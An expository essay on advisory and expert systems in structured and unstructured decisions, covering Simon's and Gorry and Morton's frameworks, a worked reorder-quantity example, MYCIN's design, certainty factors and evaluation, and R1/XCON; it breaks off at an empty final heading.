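# Advisory systems and expert systems in structured and unstructured decisions

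## Structured and unstructured decisions, and two ways a system can help

An expert system is a program that applies stored expert knowledge to a narrow problem and returns a solution. An advisory system is a program that supplies expertise to a person, who makes the decision. The classic expert systems date from the 1970s and 1980s, when researchers and companies tried to encode the knowledge of scarce specialists, such as doctors and engineers, so that a computer could apply it to new cases. Advisory systems often have the same internal parts as expert systems.

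Beemer and Gregg (2008), in *Advisory Systems to Support Decision Making*, distinguish expert systems, which solve problems in well-defined, narrowly focused domains, from advisory systems, which support decisions in more unstructured situations that have no single correct answer. By this definition, a program that works out why a pump has stopped is an expert system, and a mechanic can check its answer by opening the pump. A program that helps a company decide whether to buy a competitor is an advisory system, because two sensible boards could study the same figures and decide differently without either being wrong.

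This definition combines how much structure a decision has with whether it has one correct answer. Structure and a single correct answer usually occur together, but some ordinary decisions have only one of the two.

### Types and phases of decision

Herbert Simon, an American scholar of organizations and a founder of artificial intelligence, supplied the older terms, "programmed" and "nonprogrammed," in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). In his usage, a decision is programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and routine and people have worked out a definite procedure for it, so that they need not treat each case as new. It is nonprogrammed to the extent that it is novel and has no ready method, either because the problem has never come up before or because its structure is elusive or complex. Simon also counted a decision as nonprogrammed if it was so important that it deserved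 its own treatment. An organization might not want to rely on a procedure for such a decision even if one existed. He placed the two types at the ends of a continuum.

Simon also split decision-making into three phases. Intelligence, in the military sense of the word, is the search for conditions that call for a decision. Design is inventing, developing and analysing possible courses of action. Choice is selecting one of them. The phases seldom run in strict order. Someone designing options may need more intelligence, and each phase can contain smaller problems with their own intelligence, design and choice phases.

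Gorry and Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, put both of Simon's ideas to practical use. Companies had been installing computers since 1955, but the two MIT researchers thought that very few of the systems had changed how managers made decisions. They renamed Simon's types "structured" and "unstructured" because "programmed" suggested a computer and they wanted words that described the problem-solving. A decision is fully structured when someone can state a rule or algorithm for all three phases, which are finding the problem, generating solutions and picking the best one. It is semi-structured when one or two phases lack such a rule, and unstructured when all three do.

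In the framework, a person making an unstructured decision must provide judgment and evaluation and help define the problem, while a computer can take over much or all of the work in a highly structured decision. Semi-structured decisions can be shared between the two. If the problem is hard to find but easy to solve, a manager can search for it with the computer's help and leave the remaining phases to the machine. Where every phase is unstructured, Gorry and Morton thought that a system could offer only access to data and useful ways of displaying it. The advisory systems of later decades tried to provide more help by offering expertise as well as data.

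To show where such decisions occur, the framework classifies decisions by both structure and three levels of management activity that Robert Anthony of Harvard had described in 1965. Operational control ensures that people carry out specific tasks, management control ensures that the organization uses its resources well, and strategic planning sets its objectives.

| | Operational control | Management control | Strategic planning |
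|---|---|---|---|
| Largely structured | Order entry, inventory reordering | Analysis of budget variances, short-term forecasting | Mix of tankers in an oil fleet, factory location |
| Largely unstructured | Scheduling jobs on machines, managing project costs | Preparing a budget, planning sales and production | Mergers and acquisitions, new products |

How structured a decision is does not depend only on the level of management that makes it or the money at stake. The make-up of an oil company's tanker fleet is a high-stakes strategic question, yet Gorry and Morton expected a simulation of the economics to settle it. Assigning jobs to machines is shop-floor work, but in 1971 they knew of no good automatic method for it.

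The system builder's job also depends on the kind of problem. For a structured problem, the builder can usually take a model from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run operations, and fit it to the firm. For an unstructured one, the relevant models are mostly in the managers' heads, and the builder has to help put them into words. Gorry and Morton doubted that more data would help much with unstructured problems, because they thought most managers lacked good ways to process the information they already had. Even without a rule for the decision, a system could teach the manager by providing a model of the business that shows how a decision affects a goal.

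### Reordering stock, with numbers

The framework's example of a fully structured decision is reordering stock in a simple case, where a firm knows its demand, delivery times and costs fairly accurately. Gorry and Morton give no figures, but invented ones can show how each phase becomes arithmetic. Suppose a shop sells 3,600 units of a part each year, at a steady 10 a day over 360 days. The supplier delivers 5 days after the shop orders. Each order costs $50 to place and receive, whatever its size, and keeping one unit in stock for a year costs $4.

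In the intelligence phase, a computer can find the problem by comparing the stock level with a threshold. The shop will sell 5 × 10 = 50 units in the 5 days between ordering and delivery, so it should order when stock falls to 50. The new parts then arrive just as the shelf empties.

The design phase has to produce a quantity, and Ford Whitman Harris published a method for calculating it in 1913. He asked how many parts a factory should make in one run. Erlenkotter (2013), in *Ford Whitman Harris's Economical Lot Size Model*, describes the answer as a balance of two costs. Larger lots mean holding more stock, while smaller lots mean paying to set up the machines more often. For a shop that buys its parts, the cost of placing an order replaces the set-up cost.

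Let Q be the size of an order, D the yearly demand, S the cost of one order and H the cost of holding one unit for a year. Stock falls steadily from Q to zero, so the average stock is Q/2 and the yearly holding cost is QH/2. The shop places D/Q orders a year, at a cost of DS/Q. The total is

C = QH/2 + DS/Q

The slope of this curve is H/2 − DS/Q². The total is lowest where the slope is zero, which gives

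Q = √(2DS/H) = √(2 × 3,600 × 50 / 4) = √90,000 = 300

| Order size | Orders a year | Holding cost | Ordering cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | $200 | $1,800 | $2,000 |
| 200 | 18 | $400 | $900 | $1,300 |
| 300 | 12 | $600 | $600 | $1,200 |
| 400 | 9 | $800 | $450 | $1,250 |
| 600 | 6 | $1,200 | $300 | $1,500 |

Nothing is left to decide in the choice phase, because the formula has already ranked every possible order size by cost. The shop buys 300 units every 30 days. Small errors in the inputs do little harm, since ordering 400 units at a time would cost only $50 more over the year.

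Even this decision takes a little judgment when its assumptions don't hold. If the shop sometimes sells 70 units in 5 days, a threshold of 50 will leave some customers with nothing. The manager can raise the threshold, but how far depends on the cost of disappointing a customer. That cost includes lost goodwill, which the accounts don't record, so someone has to estimate it.

### Choosing a new market

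Suppose the owners of the same shop are now deciding which new market to enter. This decision is similar to the decisions about acquisitions and new products that Gorry and Morton class as unstructured. Each phase is hard to reduce to a procedure, for a different reason.

The choice of a new market has no equivalent of the 50-unit threshold. The question may come up because sales at home have gone flat or because a rival has opened a branch abroad, and these point to different problems. Flat sales might call for a better product rather than a new market. A program that accepts "which market?" as the question may therefore answer the wrong question, even if it answers carefully.

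Design is harder still, because a program can go through a list of options but no one can promise that the list is complete. An order size is a number, so the formula could cover all the options at once. The owners, however, could sell in a neighbouring country, sell online, seek trade customers instead of households, form a partnership, buy a local firm or wait a year, and somebody may think of another option the day before the decision.

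The choice phase lacks an agreed measure of success, so the best choice can differ between owners even when they all accept the same forecasts. For example, market A might bring a certain profit of $1 million, while market B offers an even chance of a $3 million profit or a $500,000 loss, an average profit of $1.25 million. Owners with large reserves might reasonably choose market B, while owners whom a $500,000 loss would bankrupt might just as reasonably choose market A.

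Parts of the decision have structure. Once the owners settle on a market, a price and a sales forecast, a spreadsheet can calculate the cash flow. Gorry and Morton foresaw this mixture and suggested breaking a problem into related subproblems, some for the system to solve and others for the user to handle with varying amounts of computer support. They insisted that builders model the decision process before designing the system, because builders need that model to see where to divide the problem.

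### How a decision acquires structure

Unstructured decisions can become structured over time. Gorry and Morton recall that reordering stock was once the job of a well-paid middle manager, whose skill could make a big difference to profits. By 1971, a formula did better on average than most human decision makers for standard items. Gorry and Morton expected more decisions to become structured as people studied them.

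Whether a decision counts as structured depends partly on what the people making it know and have adopted, even if the problem itself stays the same. Harris published the formula in 1913, and by 1929 other writers had produced many versions of it, with some 38 derivations counted in one survey. Yet the procedure existed on paper long before it became routine. Erlenkotter quotes a letter from Harris's grandson, a former supply officer, who remembered that the US Air Force put in a supply system using the formula in the 1960s.

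Simon (1973) took a more radical view in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, where he listed the requirements that a well-structured problem is supposed to meet. These include a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, a mechanical way to apply that criterion, and a way to represent every state that the solver might reach or consider. All the necessary computation must also be practicable. Designing a house meets almost none of these requirements. At the outset there is no definite criterion for a good design, and the possible materials range from wood and field stone to ice and camel's hides.

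Simon examined how architects design houses. They break the task into parts and recall the requirements of each part as they work on it. By the time an architect reaches the heating system, the problem may be to calculate how to keep the rooms at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside and the walls lose heat at a known rate. The task is well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large". Simon concluded that no real boundary separates the two types of problem, and that the problems of the world become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver.

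Simon wanted to show that artificial intelligence needed no new kind of process to deal with ill-structured problems, and his argument is persuasive as an account of how solvers make progress. It explains less about where their aims come from. The architect's client supplies a budget and some needs but leaves most of the goals open. Simon remarks that the more distinguished the architect, the less anyone expects the client to provide the constraints, so the client's role can differ even when the building plot is the same. In the stock example too, somebody had to choose the lowest yearly cost as the aim before the formula could give 300.

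### When no answer is definable

A decision can have a correct answer even when nobody has a workable procedure for finding it. In chess, Simon's example, the best move is well defined in principle, but in most positions nobody can carry out the computation that would find it, so chess programs rely on approximate scores. A decision can also have a procedure but no correct answer. Gorry and Morton count the discount on a customer's order as a structured decision because firm rules govern it, but those rules apply a policy the company chose, and no fact about the world makes 5 percent the right discount.

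A decision may seem to have no single correct answer because the facts are unknown, because the experts disagree, or because the answer depends on what the decision maker wants. Each of these reasons calls for a different kind of help.

Unknown facts are the least serious obstacle to using an expert system, and alone they are a poor reason not to use one. A doctor may have to treat an infection before the laboratory has identified the organism, and MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, recommended antibiotics in such cases. The organism has a definite identity even though nobody knows it yet. A program can estimate that identity from the evidence, and doctors can later check the estimate against test results.

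An expert system relies on experts' knowledge, so it is harder to build when experts disagree. If two surgeons would treat the same patient differently, the builder can follow one of them or present both opinions. A program that follows one surgeon will be consistent, but the other will consider many of its answers wrong, and there is no neutral standard for judging them. A clinical trial could settle the dispute if the surgeons disagree about which operation has the better survival rate. Often, though, they disagree because one gives more weight to length of life and the other to comfort, which a trial cannot resolve.

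When the answer depends on a person's aims, as it did with markets A and B, more data and expert consensus cannot settle it, and the person has to say what those aims are. A system can still compute the answer if the aims are stated exactly. If the owners want the highest average profit but will accept no risk of a loss above $200,000, market B drops out and the choice is mechanical again. But people often cannot state their aims so exactly in advance. They find out what they care about by looking at the options and disliking some, which is a good reason for a system to go back and forth with its user instead of taking in the facts once and returning a verdict. Luconi, Malone and Scott Morton (1985), the last a co-author of the 1971 framework, used the name "expert support systems" for programs that provide expertise to a manager who still makes the decision.

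### Inside an expert system, and what people call it

A rule-based expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base stores facts and rules about the domain, and the rules usually take the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". The inference engine applies the rules to a case. One rule might be that if stock is at or below the reorder point and no order is on its way, the shop should order 300 units. Another might be that if the supplier is about to close for 5 days, the reorder point rises by 50. The engine compares the facts of the case with the conditions of the rules, adds each new conclusion to the facts, and continues until no further rule applies. Some engines instead work backwards from a possible conclusion, looking for the facts that would establish it and prompting the user for any that are missing. Because the rules are separate from the engine, builders can correct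 a rule without rewriting the program, or use the same engine with another knowledge base.

The simplest version of this design needs favourable conditions, which helps explain why definitions of expert systems stress narrow problems. *The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982), a tutorial, begins with problems in which the data are reliable and unchanging and the possible solutions are few enough for a program to search them all. It then relaxes these assumptions, none of which concerns the user's aims, one at a time through ten more sophisticated designs, starting with techniques for unreliable data. The tightest limits therefore apply to the simplest expert systems, and by the early 1980s builders had ways to loosen them.

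The two parts also don't determine who makes the decision. When the engine concludes that the shop should order 300 units, the program can send the order to the supplier or show it to the manager and wait for approval. The program has a replacement role if it makes the decision and a support role if it helps a person make it. Some authors call any expert system in a support role an advisory system. By that definition, an owner can turn one into the other by changing its role, without changing any rules. Beemer and Gregg instead define the term by the type of problem, so a reordering program would remain an expert system even if the manager approved every order.

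"Decision support system" is a wider term than "expert system". EBSCO's *Decision Support Systems*, a reference overview, applies it to interactive tools that help managers with complex and often unstructured problems, and lists model-driven, data-driven, knowledge-driven and group support systems among the types. Only the knowledge-driven type resembles an expert system. A sales database with good charts is also a decision support system, though it contains no expert's rules. *Expert Systems in management and administration* (1992) traces the overlap in vocabulary to the fields' separate origins, as decision support systems grew out of management information systems and expert systems out of artificial intelligence. Many people still regarded the fields as unrelated in the early 1990s, even though operational researchers were working in both.

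The separate origins may also have affected design. Whitley (1990), in *Expert systems*, complained that conventional expert-system design focused too much on getting the answer, when many people with a problem cared more about how it was reached. Someone who can follow the process can allow for circumstances that the knowledge base leaves out, or look for alternatives when the answer is unwelcome. For example, a shop manager who sees that the order of 300 assumes sales of 10 a day can buy more before a street festival that no rule covers.

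## MYCIN: an expert system that recommends a treatment

MYCIN was an expert system that recommended drugs for patients with serious infections. The project was started at Stanford University in the early 1970s by Stanley Cohen, the medical school's head of clinical pharmacology; Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist; and Edward Shortliffe, a medical student new to artificial intelligence. They named it after the suffix "-mycin", which many antibiotic names share. The original system had 200 rules, and by 1978 it had almost 500.

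The Stanford group started the project in response to evidence that doctors were misusing antibiotics. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter of the developers' history, cites a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti of 1,035 patients at a community hospital, 340 of whom received antimicrobial drugs. A panel of physicians and pharmacists judged 13% of these treatment decisions rational and 66% clearly irrational. The group first planned a program that would read hospital records and warn about bad prescriptions. But a program needs a specialist's knowledge to recognise a bad prescription, and with that knowledge it could also advise doctors directly. Because the advisory program would question the doctor, the group also avoided having to link three separate Stanford computers, though this caused trouble later.

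A laboratory usually needs at least 24 to 48 hours to identify an organism, and a very sick patient cannot wait that long for treatment. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe divides the doctor's task into four decisions: whether any organism is causing significant disease, which organism it probably is, which drugs might work, and which drug or combination is best. Laboratory tests can often identify the organism eventually, but the best treatment also depends on side effects and the number of drugs, so tests of the organism alone cannot determine it.

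### One consultation

The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a June 1978 session about a real patient, a 34-year-old man whom Stanford doctors had treated without the program's help. He had neurological symptoms, and a stained sample of his spinal fluid showed no organisms. The program asked 43 questions, the early ones about his age and sex, his cultures and the drugs he was taking. After two answers about headaches and abnormal neurological signs, it linked the spinal fluid sample with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord.

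The questions come in this order because the inference engine works backwards from a goal. RULE092 states the whole task: if some organism requires treatment, list the drugs that might work and choose the best. To test this condition, the engine looks for rules that conclude whether an organism requires treatment. One of these applies to organisms that cause significant disease, so the engine next looks for rules about significance. One of those concludes that an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant. No rule can determine where a sample came from, so the program prompts the doctor for this information.

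The engine repeats this search for every condition it meets. If one condition of a rule is false, the engine drops the rule without checking the remaining conditions, which avoids many irrelevant questions. The program prompts the doctor for a laboratory result immediately and tries to deduce it only if the doctor doesn't know it. For a clinical judgment, such as whether an earlier drug was effective, the program applies its rules first and prompts the doctor only if they fail.

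In question 35, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught meningitis in hospital. Instead of answering, the user typed WHY, and the program displayed RULE545 in English. Five of the rule's conditions already held: the infection was meningitis, the stain showed no organisms, the infection was bacterial, the patient had not had neurosurgery, and he was more than 10 days old. If he had also caught the infection in hospital, the rule would give evidence of strength 0.75 for *E. coli*, 0.5 for *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and weaker evidence for other organisms. The user then typed HOW to find out why the program had concluded that the infection was bacterial, and the program listed seven rules.

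The user answered yes and later confirmed that the patient had burns, which pointed towards *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The program concluded that treatment should cover four organisms, which it had inferred from clinical evidence because the laboratory had identified none. After asking about allergies, kidney function and weight, it recommended 3.5 grams of ampicillin every 4 hours and 119 milligrams of gentamicin every 8 hours, both given into a vein. It calculated the doses for a 70-kilogram patient and warned against mixing the two drugs in one bottle.

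The user then asked for another choice and excluded ampicillin. The program offered gentamicin with penicillin and rated this regimen as equivalent to the earlier one, so the doctor had two treatments to choose from at the end of the session.

### Certainty factors

The specialists who supplied the rules used phrases such as "suggests" or "lends credence to", so the builders represented partial evidence by giving most rules a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). Users could also attach a degree of certainty to their answers.

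Suppose a rule of strength 0.7 has two conditions, which hold with certainties of 0.9 and 0.8. Both must hold for the rule to apply, so the engine uses the weaker figure and multiplies it by the strength of the rule:

0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

Now suppose a second rule contributes 0.5 to the same conclusion. Simple addition would give 1.06, which is more than certainty. The engine instead lets the second rule close half of the gap that remains between 0.56 and 1:

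0.56 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.78

The order of the rules makes no difference, since 0.5 + 0.56 × 0.5 is also 0.78. In the consultation, the evidence for a bacterial infection had reached 0.98, so RULE545 should have contributed 0.75 × 0.98 = 0.735 to the evidence for *E. coli*, which matches the program's reported 0.74 after rounding.

Contrary evidence caused more trouble. At first the program added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the developers' history, describes eight or nine rules that together support a conclusion at 0.999. A single contrary rule of 0.8 would reduce this to 0.199, just below the 0.2 the program required to accept a condition as true. In about 1977 the group began dividing the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals. In the example, this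 gives 0.199 / 0.2, or about 0.99, so one contrary rule no longer cancels all the others.

The method had no firm basis in probability theory. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the functions used to combine them. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, prefer belief networks, a similar representation that follows the laws of probability. Weak evidence also accumulated quickly. Ten rules with certainty factors of 0.3 each would raise the certainty factor of a conclusion to 0.97, even if several reflected the same underlying fact.

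These faults seem to have done little harm to MYCIN's recommendations. In 1979, William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale. When they allowed only multiples of 0.2, the recommended drugs stayed the same in all ten cases. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the drugs changed in three. One drug can kill many kinds of organism, so the program could misidentify the organism and still choose the same treatment.

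A certainty factor could also include a judgment about which mistakes were worse. The rule about burns gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, even though other organisms also infect burns, because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A doctor who saw "0.5" in the rule could not tell how much of it stood for likelihood and how much for danger. Ken Vosti, a Stanford professor of infectious diseases, warned the group in 1976 that even if Stanford's specialists could agree on the right numbers, specialists on the East Coast probably would not.

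### Testing the program against specialists

To test MYCIN, the developers needed a standard for a correct recommendation. *The Problem of Evaluation* considers two objective standards, the organism the laboratory eventually finds and the patient's recovery, and rejects both. The organism may be a rare one that no expert would have suspected, and patients sometimes die despite the best treatment or recover despite a poor one. The developers therefore counted a recommendation as correct if experts agreed with it, even if the experts later turned out to be wrong.

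In each of the first two studies, specialists reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteria in the blood. Approval was about 75% in both studies, which disappointed the developers, who had wanted 90% before any clinical use. However, the specialists knew they were judging a computer, and some seemed to hold it to a stricter standard. The studies also did not show how a human specialist would have scored.

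The third study dealt with both problems. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published by Yu, Fagan and colleagues in 1979, compared ten prescribers on ten cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases from a county hospital's records. The cases were difficult and included tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. MYCIN prescribed treatments from the same written summaries as eight people from Stanford: five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow in the field, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a medical student. The tenth prescription for each case was the treatment the patient had actually received.

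Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one prescriber was a computer. For each case they wrote their own recommendation and then rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable | Cases accepted by at least 5 of 8 evaluators | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
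|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored 65%, while the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5% and ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%. This supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists, but it is weak evidence that the program was better than the best of them, because its lead over the top faculty member was two ratings out of 80. The differences among all ten prescribers were statistically significant, but the ten included a student who scored 30%.

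Yu and colleagues name the small number of cases as the study's main limitation. They kept to ten because each evaluator already had to study ten complicated patients and rate 100 prescriptions. They had also deliberately chosen hard cases and expected specialists to agree more often about routine ones. The written summaries may also have helped the program, since doctors normally examine the patient. Evaluators in the first study had complained that they couldn't get a feel for a patient from a typescript.

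The last column of the table uses a more objective measure, whether the treatment would have worked against the organism that the laboratory identified. MYCIN, three of the faculty specialists and the actual treatment succeeded in all ten cases. The others failed seven times in total, five of them in a single case of tuberculous meningitis. The prescribers rank differently on this measure than in the evaluators' opinions. For example, Faculty 5's prescriptions would have worked in every case, but the evaluators rejected more than half of them.

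Coverage alone is too lenient a test, because a doctor can pass it by prescribing several powerful drugs at once. The physicians who had treated the patients gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Extra drugs can have toxic effects and allow a second infection to take hold. MYCIN covered every organism with a more selective choice of drugs.

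### What the specialists disagreed about

MYCIN failed to win a majority in three cases. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, it recommended penicillin. Four evaluators had chosen the same drug, but the other four wanted to add chloramphenicol and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. MYCIN also recommended penicillin for a group B *Streptococcus* infection, where most evaluators preferred ampicillin with gentamicin, and for a *Listeria* infection, where most used two drugs.

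In all three cases, MYCIN recommended one drug and its critics wanted two. As with the two surgeons, a trial could settle only part of this dispute, because a second drug gives more protection but raises the risk of side effects, and doctors can disagree about how much each matters.

Such disagreement was common in the study. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the ratings in 1979, and *The Problem of Evaluation* reports the results. Two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. The evaluators judged the prescription acceptable in 428 of their 800 ratings, so two people who accepted prescriptions at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, fewer than six of the eight evaluators gave the same verdict.

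Letsinger found no simple explanation for the disagreement. A few unusual cases did not account for it, nor did differences between strict and lenient evaluators. There were slight signs of rival schools of thought, but too few to explain much. Letsinger also treated the evaluators' own recommendations as additional prescriptions and scored them by the other evaluators' ratings. These recommendations averaged about 70%, and half of the evaluators scored higher than MYCIN. The evaluators may have had an advantage, because they could have read the ten prescriptions before writing their own. Even so, the developers concluded that their original target of 90% had probably been unrealistic.

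These results make MYCIN hard to place in Beemer and Gregg's scheme, which classifies systems by type of problem. The organism has one correct identity, but the study tested the choice of treatment before that identity is known, which often has several defensible answers. Yu and colleagues described their method as a way to analyse decisions with "no clear right or wrong choice". *The Problem of Evaluation* claims more broadly that people tend to build expert systems precisely where decisions depend heavily on judgment. On that view, a narrow field of knowledge makes an expert system possible, even if the field doesn't supply a single answer to every question.

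### Why MYCIN did not enter clinical use

Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the developers explain that they could have tried it in a clinic with little extra effort but expected doctors to reject it for practical reasons. Their explanation therefore rests on a prediction, though they knew the program and the hospital well.

They thought, first, that few doctors would feel a need for MYCIN. Studies had shown that antibiotic prescribing was poor, but most doctors seemed satisfied with their own. Using the system also added to their work. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of typed questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. The group had avoided linking the computers at the start, and later it lacked the resources to do so. When the machine was busy,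 a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour.

The reasoning method made the sessions more frustrating. The builders chose backward chaining largely because it let the program ask questions with one- or two-word answers, so it would not have to interpret a doctor's free description of a patient. But a doctor who already knew the crucial fact had to wait for the program to ask about it. Alain Bonnet, a visiting researcher, built an addition called BAOBAB that let users volunteer information at the start, but it never worked well enough to include.

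The project also had problems unrelated to its users. Two of the physicians who supplied its medical knowledge were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and the researchers had become more interested in new designs. They stopped active work on MYCIN in late 1978 and turned to a cancer-treatment program, ONCOCIN. Within five years, new antibiotics had made MYCIN's rules outdated.

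*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* reports a survey of 146 physicians that Teach and Shortliffe conducted in 1980 to learn what doctors wanted. Eighty-five had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors who had not signed up. The physicians rated possible requirements for a consultation program on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

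| Requirement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions to the doctor | 1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display common sense | 0.75 |
| Demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

The doctors could have cared about accuracy and still given error-free performance low ratings. The questionnaire asked whether a program should "never" make an error, and a doctor who tolerates occasional mistakes in human colleagues could reasonably reject that demand. The respondents were more willing to accept programs that helped with their work than programs that took over tasks they traditionally did themselves. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, no matter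 how accurate it was.

The sample limits how far these findings apply, because almost all of the doctors had ties to Stanford or another academic centre and only 41% of those outside the course returned the questionnaire. The survey also recorded what doctors said they wanted, which may differ from what would have made them use a program. MYCIN already offered explanations, the most popular requirement, but its developers still expected doctors to refuse to use it because of the time and effort it took. Ease of use received a fairly low rating in the survey, perhaps because few respondents had sat through a consultation.

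### A consultant whose advice the doctor could refuse

MYCIN was an advisory system from the beginning, because its developers intended the user to make the final decision. In their first grant application, in October 1973, they promised a program that would give physicians "consultative advice", and the program's opening instructions described its purpose as advising the user. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* calls it both an expert system and a consultation system.

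A doctor who disagreed with MYCIN could also ask for alternatives, or enter a prescription for the program to compare with its own. The typescript shows such a comparison for a three-year-old girl with suspected meningitis. The user named the possible organisms, and MYCIN recommended ampicillin with chloramphenicol. When the user proposed carbenicillin instead, the program found no medical reason not to give it to her. But it ranked the drug as a third choice for one of the organisms and advised against it, though the doctor could still prescribe it.

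But MYCIN's developers also wanted it to substitute for infectious disease specialists when none was available. It would then support the treating doctor but replace the colleague that doctor would otherwise have consulted. The doctor could refuse MYCIN's advice but might not know enough to tell when to refuse it. The explanations were meant to help, because a doctor who could not have written RULE545 could still notice that one of its conditions was false for the patient. The published evaluations tested MYCIN's prescriptions alone, a kind of test that the researcher David Woods later criticised. Nobody measured whether doctors prescribed better after consulting MYCIN, so it is unknown whether the explanations would have helped in practice.

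## XCON and the limits of rule-based expert systems

MYCIN never reached routine clinical use, but R1, a rule-based system from the same period, was adopted and remained in use in factories. Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American manufacturer, used R1 to configure computers and later renamed it XCON. Configuring a computer means checking that an order includes every part the machine needs, then working out where each part goes and how the parts connect. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed the first full version in less than a person-year, and Digital began using it regularly in January 1980.

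Digital let customers choose their components individually, so most systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical system had about 90 components. Employees called technical editors checked each order for missing or incompatible parts and drew up instructions for the technicians who assembled the machine. This work had become a bottleneck, as Polit, a Digital engineer, recalls in *R1 And Beyond*, and many attempts to automate it had failed.

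### Why configuration suited rules

The job was difficult mainly because of the amount of detail. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, counts about 420 components for the VAX-11/780, the first model the program handled, with an average of eight relevant properties each. That makes more than 3,300 facts, not counting the constraints on how the parts fit together. Circuit boards, for example, plug into frames called backplanes, which have either 4 or 9 slots. A box has room for five 4-slot backplanes. A 9-slot backplane can usually replace two of them, but not the second and third, because one voltage regulator serves the first two positions and another serves the rest.

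If-then rules suit such constraints because each constraint applies only under particular conditions, and a builder can write a rule for it without planning the whole program first. Much of the knowledge was unwritten, so McDermott had to collect it piece by piece and needed a program he could add to as he learned more. *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) attributes the failure of three earlier attempts at Digital partly to conventional programming, which made it hard to see how the parts of a program interacted or to add new knowledge.

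The choice of machine was also lucky. The project nearly began with Digital's PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints. McDermott wrote in *The Formative Years* (1981) that if it had, Digital would probably never have adopted R1.

Configuration is a largely structured decision by Gorry and Morton's test, because rules can be used to find the faults in an order, generate arrangements and choose one. The same parts can often be put together in several ways that work, and R1 looked for one acceptable arrangement. Digital's engineers agreed on what made an arrangement acceptable, and customers had little reason to care which one they got.

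### How R1 built up a configuration

Unlike MYCIN's inference engine, which worked backwards from a goal, R1's worked forwards from the facts of the order, a method called forward chaining. The engine kept descriptions of the ordered components, and everything it had worked out so far, in a store called working memory. It applied one rule at a time, often adding a piece to the configuration. If two rules matched and one used all the facts in the other plus some more, the engine chose the more specific rule.

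Four of R1's rules about power supplies show the process. Suppose the engine has just placed a unibus adaptor, which connects the main computer to slower devices, in a cabinet. The cabinet has room for a power supply, but the order has no spare one. One rule adds a supply of the right voltage and frequency to the order. A general rule could now mount the supply in the cabinet, but a unibus adaptor also needs an H7101 regulator, so a special rule first adds one to the order. A second special rule then mounts the supply and the regulator together. It takes precedence over the general rule because it uses more facts. For most other modules, the general rule would have mounted the supply alone.

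R1 divided the whole job into six main subtasks, following the approach of the human experts:

1. Check the order for serious faults, such as incompatible voltages.
2. Fill the processor cabinets.
3. Put circuit boards into boxes, and the boxes into further cabinets.
4. Assign connection panels.
5. Lay out the equipment on the floor.
6. Choose the cables.

Each rule names the subtask it belongs to, so only the rules for the current subtask can apply. Configuring an order typically took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each, and a program that tried every combination would never have finished. R1 rarely had to undo a decision. McDermott explains that this required the facts available at each step to be enough to determine an acceptable next step, and the decisions to come in an order where each one affected only what was still open. For example, the program could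 not check a circuit board's position without knowing how far along the connecting cable the board was, so it assigned the boxes to cabinets first. Human configurers, especially novices, often made decisions in the wrong order and had to go back.

The third subtask broke this pattern. Circuit boards have an ideal sequence, which depends on their priority and speed, but they also have to fit into limited space without drawing too much power. Nobody knew how to solve such a packing problem without some trial and error. R1 tried the ideal sequence first, then one with minor departures, then any sequence that fitted. If all of these failed, it added another box to the order and started the subtask again.

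### Accuracy, savings and upkeep

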